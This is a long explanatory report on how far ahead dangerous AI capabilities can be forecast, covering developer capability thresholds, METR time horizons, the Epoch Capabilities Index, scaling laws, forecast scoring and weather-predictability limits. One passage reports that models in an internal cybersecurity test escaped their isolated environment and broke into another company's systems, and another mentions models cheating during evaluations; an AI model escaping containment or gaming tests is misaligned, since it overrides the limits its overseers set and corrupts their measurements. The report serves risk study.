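# How Far Ahead Dangerous AI Capabilities Can Be Forecast

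## Dangerous capabilities and the ways of forecasting them

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating what harmful things an AI system will be able to do before anyone can test it, and often before anyone has built it. AI developers, governments and independent research groups all make such forecasts because nobody programs a modern AI system's abilities by hand. A developer chooses a design, data and an amount of computing power ("compute"), trains the model, and then tests it to find out what it can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on predicting a model's abilities before training it: "it's like a fun guessing game for us." Safeguards take time to build, so a test that reveals a dangerous capability only once a model has it may come too late.

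A forecast's lead time is the time between issuing it and the event it is about. Forecasts generally get worse as lead time grows. Meteorologists have studied this decline for decades, and they distinguish the part that better instruments and models can reduce from the part that is unavoidable. Whether forecasts of AI have a similar hard limit is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what people forecast and how.

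### What counts as dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable large-scale harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls an ability dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. The danger therefore depends on who is using the model. A model that can explain uranium enrichment brings a novice hardly any closer to a bomb, because the novice still has no centrifuges, but a state with trained staff and civilian reactors might gain more. Forecasting dangerous capabilities is harder than predicting a test score, since forecasters must also consider the obstacles that remain outside the model.

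A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves AI. Most thresholds in these areas are written descriptions with no test score attached.

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

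Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for biology. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and a model reaches it if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

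Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if overall AI capability advances at double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. The worry is that faster AI research would bring on the other dangers sooner.

Even when a threshold is this detailed, people can disagree about when it was crossed. In a filing before its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the doubling condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already met it, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had unusual access to the company for the assessment. Cotra works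 at METR but had no part in it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily determine who is right. Forecasts of when a threshold will be crossed are subject to the same vagueness, however good the method.

### How an evaluation works

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, usually a set of tasks with a scoring rule. In Barnett and Thiergart's description, evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that require the same skills, try to get the model to do them, and take some action, such as withholding release, if it succeeds. They need proxies because testing the harm itself would be unethical. In cybersecurity, a common proxy is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a purpose-built computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text.

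*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a model. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and repeatedly lets it act and see the result. They adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks. Then they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may process, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Programs and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and the reviewers rescore them where necessary. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

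Scoring is often pass or fail, but the choice of task can matter more. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect from AI access on completing the multistage work. Someone forecasting "help with biology" would have to specify whether they mean writing a protocol or completing the laboratory work.

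Passing an evaluation proves that a model has the tested ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because better prompts, tools or extra training might have brought it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats evaluation results as lower bounds on a model's abilities.

To forecast the dangerous abilities of models that do not exist yet, evaluators look for precursors, which are measurable changes that come before those abilities. For example, a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write code with a well-hidden backdoor. This approach works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is wide enough for someone to test a model within it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no existing method can predict how wide the gap will be, or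 whether there will be one.

### Two scales of capability

Forecasters also need a quantity that keeps rising long enough to show a trend. Scores on a single test are poorly suited to this because good models soon pass nearly everything on it. Much of the forecasting literature relies on two scales that avoid this problem.

METR's task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related work, from choices that take a person a second to projects of 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them. For each AI system they then fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve of success against task length:

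p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half when x is zero, which happens when t = h. The time horizon h is therefore the length of task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

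The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. The human times are those of capable newcomers. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

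Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also may not mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In May 2026, METR also added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

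The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale; Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, with A here standing for the model's capability:

score = σ(α(A − D))

D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability A equals D should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates every A, D and α together from the table of scores, without using release dates or compute, and then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A gain of 20 points therefore equals the gap between those two models and has no absolute meaning.

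The slopes matter for anyone watching a single test. Epoch AI estimates that the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Steady progress on the index would therefore look gradual on WeirdML and rather sudden on ARC-AGI.

The two scales mostly agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that its capability estimates explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But both scales measure general or software ability, and neither measures how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Deciding which score on either scale corresponds to a danger threshold takes further judgment. The gap between score and threshold is smallest for AI research, where METR used Anthropic's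 internal version of the Epoch index to measure whether progress had doubled.

### Three routes to a forecast

One way to forecast a model's capabilities is to test it during training. Training changes the model's internal numbers in many small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A forecaster can test the checkpoints, plot their scores against the number of steps and extend the curve to the end of the run. Little changes between the forecast and the end of training, since the design and usually much of the data stay the same. The drawback is that much of the model's ability already exists when the forecast is made. For some dangers, such as theft of an inadequately secured model, creating the model is already a risk.

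Another way is to train a series of small models by the same recipe and extrapolate to a big one. The tool for this is a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's error or score to its size, data or training compute. A common form is

L = aC^(−b) + c

L is the loss, the model's average error at predicting text it has not seen. C is the compute used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The constant a sets the size of the error that compute can remove, and b sets how fast that error shrinks as compute grows. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable error by about 11%, and a thousand times would cut it by about 29%. The forecaster estimates a, b and c from the small models, then uses the large model's C to predict its loss.

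That yields a forecast of the loss, L. Forecasting whether the model can break into a bank also requires knowing how loss relates to ability, and the dispute over emergent capabilities (abilities that seem to appear abruptly in larger models) is largely about that relationship. The forecast of L also depends on the training recipe staying the same, because new data or a better training method can change all three constants.

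The remaining method uses the release dates of past models instead of the inputs. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and found a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. The forecast depends heavily on which years are fitted. When Kwa and colleagues fitted only the 2024 models, they found a doubling time of 143 days. Going from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, which would take 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling and 2.5 years at 143.

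People can also forecast over calendar time by judgment, with or without fitting a curve. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Two scores are hardly enough to fit a curve, but OpenAI expected the trajectory to continue and planned as though each new model could reach "High", the cyber threshold below "Critical".

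### Why lead times do not convert freely

Forecasts from checkpoints give lead time in training steps, those from scaling laws give it as a factor of compute, and those from past releases give it in months. Converting between these units requires knowing how and when developers train their models. The table shows some example conversions, assuming a large training run that lasts 60 days at a constant pace and, where it matters, training compute that grows fivefold a year.

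| Basis of the forecast | Lead time in its own unit | Lead time in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint two-thirds of the way through the run | The last third of the steps (1.5 times the compute) | 20 days |
| A small model finished a week before the run starts | A factor of 1,000 in compute | Under 10 weeks to the finished model |
| Today's largest model, extrapolated to a future one | A factor of 1,000 in compute | About 4.3 years |

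The last two rows have the same lead time in compute. In the last row, compute must first grow a thousandfold, which takes log 1,000 / log 5 ≈ 4.3 years at five times a year. In the row above it, the developer already owns the computers and chose to train a small model first. A scaling law that holds over a factor of 1,000 is an achievement in prediction, but it may give only a few weeks of warning.

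The time it takes to reach a given increase in compute can also change. Developers often count "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In an example in Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold increase would take 6.3 years in raw compute and 3.1 years in effective compute. If the rate of progress doubled, as in Anthropic's threshold, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, and the same increase would take about 1.6 years. According to Cotra's summary, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

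Even a forecast in months needs a clear end point. Kwa and colleagues date each model by its public announcement, but a model can be dangerous before then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. For a danger of that kind, a correct forecast of the release date would have overstated the warning time. Testing also takes up some of that time. The one or two weeks that METR needs for an evaluation are negligible compared with four years, but they could take most of the 20 days left after a late checkpoint.

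## Forecast skill and the skill horizon

To measure how forecasts get worse with lead time, we need a way to score them. The share of forecasts that came true is a poor score. If 2 out of 20 new AI models cross some capability threshold, someone who answers "no" for every model is right 90% of the time but gives no warning of either crossing. Meteorologists therefore compare a forecast with a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have made. Skill is how much better the forecast scores than the baseline.

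### Scoring a probability

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the standard score is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The overall score is the average over many events.

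The Brier score is strictly proper, a property that *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) sets out in general form. It means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they really believe. If they believe q and report p, they should expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The squared term is zero only when p equals q. The rest is unavoidable, because even someone who knows the correct probability doesn't know the outcome.

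In weather, the usual baseline is climatology, the long-run distribution of outcomes for a place and season. For a yes-or-no event this is just the base rate b, the share of past occasions on which the event happened, and it has an expected score of b(1 − b). Skill is then

skill = 1 − (forecast's average score / baseline's average score)

*GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, gives the same formula for events such as cyclones. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one worse than the baseline has negative skill.

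In the example of the 20 models, giving every model the base rate of 10% scores 0.09. That forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no skill. Answering "no" every time scores 0.10, a skill of −0.11, even though it is right 90% of the time. A forecaster who gives the two dangerous models a 50% chance and each of the others 5% scores 0.027, a skill of 0.70, but never rates a crossing as more likely than not. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) breaks skill down into how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is more likely from those when it is less likely, minus a penalty for probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies.

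*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, points out that the skill score, unlike the Brier score, is not proper. The problem is clearest when someone computes skill for each event separately and averages the results. With a base rate of 10%, the baseline scores 0.01 when the event does not occur and 0.81 when it does, so the same squared error counts 81 times as much when the event does not occur. A forecaster who believed the chance was 50% would get the best expected score by reporting about 1%. Averaging the forecaster's and the baseline's Brier scores over all events before dividing mostly removes this incentive to misreport.

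### Scoring a range of outcomes

Many AI forecasts are about a quantity, such as METR's task time horizon. Forecasters can score these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome of x or less. H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual outcome and 1 otherwise. At any x, the squared difference between F(x) and H(x) is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be x or less?" The CRPS therefore adds up Brier scores over every threshold, as *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) notes. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

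If a forecast is a single number, its CRPS equals its absolute error, according to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020). This makes it possible to compare people who name a number with people who give a range. Someone who names a number and misses by 10 points scores 10. A bell curve with the same central guess and a standard deviation of 10 points scores about 6. If the central guess is exactly right, the single number scores 0 and the bell curve about 2.3.

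*The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) illustrates the idea with invented forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. The observed height is 560, in tens of meters. Climatology is a broad curve centered on 550, with a CRPS of 7.4. Three forecasts with increasing lead times are centered on 561, 558 and 555, each wider than the last, with CRPS of 0.3, 1.9 and 3.8. Dividing each CRPS by climatology's 7.4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives skill of about 0.96, 0.74 and 0.49. The forecast with the longest lead time is centered 50 meters too low, but its CRPS is still about half of climatology's.

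### The skill horizon in weather

The skill horizon is the lead time at which a forecast stops beating its baseline. Buizza and Leutbecher measured it in forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used 32-day forecasts started on 107 dates, the Mondays and Thursdays from July 2012 to July 2013. Each forecast was an ensemble of 51 runs of the weather model with slightly different starting conditions and simulated model errors, and the spread of the runs gave a probability distribution. The researchers subtracted the model's systematic errors, estimated by running it on the previous 20 years. Their baseline was 100 sequences of past weather from the same time of year.

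At each lead time, they averaged the CRPS over all start dates and a large region, then compared the ensemble's average with the baseline's. Luck could produce a small advantage, so they calculated a margin of error that allowed for the similarity between neighboring start dates. The skill horizon is the lead time at which they could no longer be 99% confident that the ensemble was better.

For weather at a particular place and moment, the horizon was 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and the region. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had estimated a limit of about two weeks in 1969. Averages stayed predictable for longer, and each extra day of averaging extended the horizon by about half a day. For eight-day average temperatures in the lower atmosphere of the Northern Hemisphere, the ensemble still had skill at 28 days, the longest lead the researchers could check.

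These figures depend on the method as well as the atmosphere. Without the correction for habitual errors, the horizon for tropical temperatures at a given moment falls from 22 days to 12.5. With more start dates, a smaller advantage would pass the 99% test, so the horizon might lengthen even if the forecasts were no better. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) also cautions that skill close to the horizon is so small that few people may be able to use it. Someone who needs a skill of, say, 0.5 before acting has less lead time than the full horizon.

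### Baselines for a quantity that keeps rising

Climatology is a sensible baseline for weather forecasts because the weather keeps returning to the same range. Past AI scores, however, lie almost entirely below the next record, so anyone who expects progress to continue will beat a baseline made from them. Buizza and Leutbecher describe a milder version of this problem. Because the climate is warming, a forecaster who gets the warming right could show skill at very long lead times against a baseline of the past 20 years' weather, without being able to predict any particular week.

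The simplest replacement is a forecast of no change. Another is a forecast that the old trend will continue, with a margin of error that widens over time. For thresholds, forecasters can use the base rate of past crossings.

Whether a forecast has skill can depend on whether it is compared with a forecast of no change or with the old trend. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record was 136.6 in September 2024, set by OpenAI's o1-mini, and 147.1 in April 2025, set by o3. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The slower pace can serve as the old trend that someone might have extended in September 2024. Suppose another forecaster had predicted a record of 140 for the following April. Since all these forecasts are single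 numbers, the CRPS of each is the size of its error.

| Forecast for April 2025 | Predicted record | Miss | Skill against no change | Skill against the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 136.6 | 10.4 | 0 | −0.52 |
| Old trend, 6 points a year | 140.2 | 6.9 | 0.34 | 0 |
| The forecaster's 140 | 140.0 | 7.1 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Faster trend, 14 points a year | 144.9 | 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

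The prediction of 140 has a skill of 0.32 against a no-change baseline and essentially none against the old trend, though a single outcome can't establish skill, and nobody knew the 14 points a year at the time. The no-change baseline gets easier to beat as lead time grows, because its error keeps growing for as long as progress continues. Against it, even "AI will be better in five years" would count as a skillful forecast, and a forecaster with a rough idea of the average pace could have an unlimited skill horizon.

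The old trend is a harder test, but whether 2025 counts as faster than that trend or as a continuation of it depends on the scale and the years fitted. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the best models' rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. They also extended the trend from early September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. METR (2026), by contrast, described the growth of its time horizon during 2025 as consistent with historical trends.

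The fair procedure is to fix the baseline on the day of the forecast, using only the data available then, because it would be easy to pick the most flattering trend afterward. With only that data, the forecaster can't be sure whether the trend has just changed. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it falsely detected a change in 38% of the cases where there was none.

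Extrapolation cannot predict breaks, a limit that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to all trend methods. This is a reason to use the old trend as a baseline, since a forecaster who sees a break coming will then score better than the baseline. Forecasters also need to choose the scale in advance. If they scored forecasts of METR's time horizon in minutes instead of logarithms, a modest percentage error on the newest model would outweigh every error on the older ones.

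Most capability thresholds have no score to extrapolate, so neither of these baselines works for them and only the base rate is left. Unlike rain, which recurs, a threshold is crossed only once, so its base rate has to come from other thresholds that may not be comparable. The estimate is also very uncertain. For example, two crossings in 20 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The base rate also ignores how close current models are to the threshold, so a forecaster could beat it just by following test scores.

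### How quickly an extrapolated trend gets worse

To use the old trend as a baseline for the CRPS, a forecaster needs to know how fast its margin of error should widen. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive this for a random walk with drift. Let y be a measure on which progress is roughly linear. At each step, which might be a year,

next y = current y + μ + n

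The drift μ is the average progress per step, and n is a random shock with mean zero and variance K². Shocks are permanent in this model, so after an unusually good year, progress continues from the higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average change over the past m steps. To forecast t steps ahead, they add t times this estimate to the latest value. The result can be wrong for two reasons:

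- The t shocks still to come each have a variance of K². If they are independent, their sum has a variance of tK².
- The estimate of μ is an average over m past shocks, so its error has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that error by t, which multiplies its variance by t², giving t²K²/m.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

variance of the forecast error = K²(t + t²/m)

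With six past steps (m = 6), and in units of K², the variance grows like this:

| Lead t | From future shocks (t) | From the uncertain drift (t²/6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| 12 | 12.00 | 24.00 | 36.00 |

Future shocks cause most of the forecast error until the lead time equals the length of the record. Beyond that, uncertainty about the drift causes most of it, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to lead time. A longer record reduces only the error from estimating the drift.

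Suppose that yearly shocks to the Epoch index have a standard deviation of 3 points and that the forecaster has six years of data. The standard deviation of the forecast error is then 3.2 points at one year, 4.9 at two and 7.7 at four. If the index rises 14 points a year, a four-year forecast of when it will reach some level would typically be off by about six to seven months. But this assumes that the drift never changes. A single change in drift between 6 and 14 points a year would make a difference of 32 points over four years, more than four times the standard deviation of the four-year forecast error.

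The margin also depends on the shocks being permanent. Forecasters often fit an ordinary regression line instead, as Kwa and colleagues did for the time horizon. The usual margin of error for such a line is narrower because it treats each deviation as temporary, so it includes uncertainty about the slope but not the accumulating shocks. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than the regression line, especially at short lead times.

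With a baseline like this, skill need not run out the way it does in weather forecasting. A weather forecast's error grows until it matches that of climatology, which is about the same at every lead. The error of an extrapolated trend grows without limit, so a forecast can become less accurate and keep its skill. For well-calibrated bell curves, the expected CRPS is proportional to the standard deviation, so skill is easy to calculate from the formula. Early access to results is most useful at short leads. Measured against someone extrapolating from six public steps, an employee of an AI developer who has already seen the result of the next step has a skill of 1 at a lead of one step, 0.35 at two, 0.20 at four and 0.11 at twelve. A better estimate of the underlying pace is most useful at long leads. Against the same baseline, an outsider with no advance knowledge but a record of twelve past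 steps has a skill of only 0.04 at one step, rising to 0.11 at four and 0.18 at twelve.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on cost records for technologies such as transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics and beer. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then backtested the formula on each one, moving through the record year by year and forecasting later costs using only the data up to that year. Each forecast estimated the drift from the previous five annual changes, and they compared it with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. To make the errors comparable across technologies, they divided each error by the technology's recent volatility.

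The errors grew with lead time about as t + t²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. A version of the model in which good years tend to follow good years matched the errors at almost every lead. That match is partly built in, because the researchers chose the strength of this correlation (0.63) to fit the errors, while the estimate from the cost records was about 0.25. Still, they adjusted only one number to fit the errors at 20 different leads. Using up to 16 past changes instead of five reduced the errors roughly as the formula predicts.

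This is fairly good evidence that people can know in advance how unreliable a technology forecast will be. The records include some breaks in trend, but these were not frequent or large enough to spoil the result. Still, there are reasons to expect AI forecasts to do worse. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using their whole records, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would keep improving. At leads beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, and AI is improving faster than any they tested. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest case, fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while METR's time horizon, which doubles every 207 days, grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

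A follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), tested cost forecasts based on how much of a product the world had made so far, on the theory that costs fall with experience. These forecasts were only slightly better than extrapolating the cost trend over time, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. Something similar could be true of AI forecasts that add data on computing power or investment, so a more detailed model may not have more skill than a simple trend line.

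### One history to check against

Weather forecasters can check their methods on a huge number of cases. The 107 start dates came from a single year, each forecast covered much of the globe, and the weather model could also be run on 20 earlier years. AI forecasters have only one short history to test against. The period from GPT-2 in early 2019 to late 2026 fits at most three two-year forecasts that don't overlap, and fewer if the forecaster needs the first few years to estimate a trend.

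With 107 independent cases, a forecaster passes the 99% test if their average advantage over the baseline is at least 0.23 times the standard deviation of that advantage from case to case. The weather cases were not fully independent, so their threshold is somewhat higher. With only three cases, the average advantage must be about 4 times the standard deviation, which hardly any realistic forecaster of AI could achieve. A failure to show skill at two years would therefore be weak evidence that no skill exists.

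Counting model releases instead of years gives forecasters more data points, but these are not independent. In the data of Ho and colleagues, every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so a forecaster who failed to anticipate reasoning models would have been wrong about all of them. Farmer and Lafond compensated for short historical records by combining data on many technologies. Combining many AI benchmarks is less useful because the benchmarks all test the same few models, and a surprise on one tends to show up on the others.

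The public measurements also come from very few sources. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the evidence on 62 selected AI systems. Only 26 had a METR time horizon, and only seven had both a time horizon and a public estimate of training compute. METR supplied 52 of the audit's 71 main measurements, and the overall concentration was equivalent to having 1.85 equally important sources. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, most of the evidence has the same flaw. The audit doesn't cover every system, and Costa notes that developers' private records may be much denser, but outside forecasters can't use those records.

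Changes in the tests also make forecasts harder to judge. When METR revised its time horizon measure, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Costa compared the seven systems with results on both versions and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who fitted a trend to the old version and checked it against the new one could seem to have underestimated progress, even if the models had improved exactly as predicted. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference, or 1.1 doublings on the new version for each one on the old, would take about 31 systems measured on both.

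The shortage is worst at the lead times that matter most for planning. The years since GPT-2 contain about 90 separate one-month periods, though many had no new record. They contain only one complete four-year period that leaves any earlier data for estimating a trend. Forecasters can therefore hope to demonstrate skill at lead times of a few months well before they can at several years.

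## Practical and intrinsic limits in weather and climate

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best global weather forecasts were useful up to about 7 days ahead around 1990 and up to about 10 days ahead by 2018. A forecast counts as useful here if its predicted departures from normal, mapped across the forecast area, have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed ones. Better satellites, models and computers account for the gain. Meteorologists have long asked how many more days such improvements could add, and whether there is a limit that no improvement could overcome.

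### Two limits

Zhang and colleagues, building on Lorenz, define practical predictability as the ability to predict with realistic errors in the forecast model and its starting data. Intrinsic predictability is the ability to predict when the model and starting data are nearly perfect, and it sets a limit that "cannot be extended by any means."

The equations of the atmosphere are deterministic, so a perfect model with exact starting data would be right forever. The intrinsic limit is therefore defined using nearly perfect data. Let T(ε) be the lead time at which a forecast with a starting error of size ε stops being useful. The practical limit is T for today's ε and today's model. The intrinsic limit is the value T approaches, with a perfect model, as ε shrinks toward zero. If T instead grows without bound, there is no intrinsic limit.

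Chaos alone does not produce one. In a simple chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially, as εe^(λt), and reaches some unacceptable size Δ at

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

If errors double every two days, each halving of the starting error extends the useful forecast by two days, without end. Errors grow in this way in Lorenz's 1963 chaos equations. These equations do not describe how motions of different sizes affect each other, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains, so they can't show whether forecasts have a finite limit. Lorenz took up that question in 1969, proposing that two nearly identical states of the atmosphere become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a fixed time, however small the original difference.

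### Why halving the error buys less and less time

Small motions in the atmosphere change faster than large ones. A thundercloud can form and collapse within an hour or so, while a large storm system takes days. Errors in the small motions therefore grow quickly, until forecasts of those motions are no better than guesses. These errors also cause errors in slightly larger motions, which grow more slowly and spread to still larger motions. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) estimates that after about a day, this process produces errors of around one degree in temperature and one meter per second in wind speed in the large-scale weather, even if the forecast starts with no large-scale error.

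If better instruments removed all errors from features larger than some size, the forecaster would gain only the time errors take to spread back up from that size. Halving that size would add the time errors take to spread from the new size to the old one, but each halving adds less time than the one before. Lutsko (2019), in *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?*, makes the same point about improving a model's resolution to 2.5 km and then 1.25 km.

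Whether the total gain is finite depends on the energy spectrum, which describes how the wind's energy is divided among features of different sizes. Suppose the energy is proportional to k^(−p), where k is the number of waves that fit into a given distance. A larger p means that small features have less of the energy. The typical time for a feature of size L to change is then proportional to L^((3−p)/2). If p is less than 3, small features have enough energy to change faster than large ones, and the lead time has a finite limit. If p is 3 or more, they don't, and forecasters could extend the lead time indefinitely by reducing the error.

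The table shows the difference for an invented case in which errors take one day to spread from 500-km features to 1,000-km ones. With p = 5/3, each later step takes 0.63 times as long as the one before.

| Largest features with errors at the start | Days until errors reach 1,000-km features, p = 5/3 | The same, p = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 1.0 | 1 |
| 250 km | 1.6 | 2 |
| 125 km | 2.0 | 3 |
| 63 km | 2.3 | 4 |
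| 31 km | 2.4 | 5 |
| Vanishingly small | 2.7 | No limit |

Lorenz calculated that, with a p of 5/3, the limit of forecasting is about an hour for features the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for storm systems and 16.8 days for the largest weather patterns on Earth.

Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, report that the main objection to Lorenz's model was that it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a 5/3 spectrum at the scale of storm systems. In the real atmosphere, p is close to 3 for features larger than about 400 km and falls to about 5/3 only below that. Later work with other simplified models supported his theory, but the evidence that it applies to the real atmosphere comes mostly from full weather models.

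### How many days are left to gain

Researchers estimate the intrinsic limit by running the same weather model several times from almost identical starting states and measuring how fast the runs diverge. They treat one run as the real atmosphere and the others as forecasts of it, so the forecasts have no model error.

Zhang and colleagues used the European Centre's 9-km model to test how much further ahead weather could be forecast with better starting data. They started 20-day ensembles of ten runs on six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the starting states differed by as much as present-day uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. In the other, the differences were a tenth as large. With present-day differences, the runs became as unlike each other as they would ever get after 10 to 12 days. With the smaller differences, this took 14 to 15 days. The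 correlation between the runs and the real weather fell to 0.6 at around 10 days in the first set and 13 to 15 days in the second. Improving the starting data tenfold would therefore extend forecasts by up to five days.

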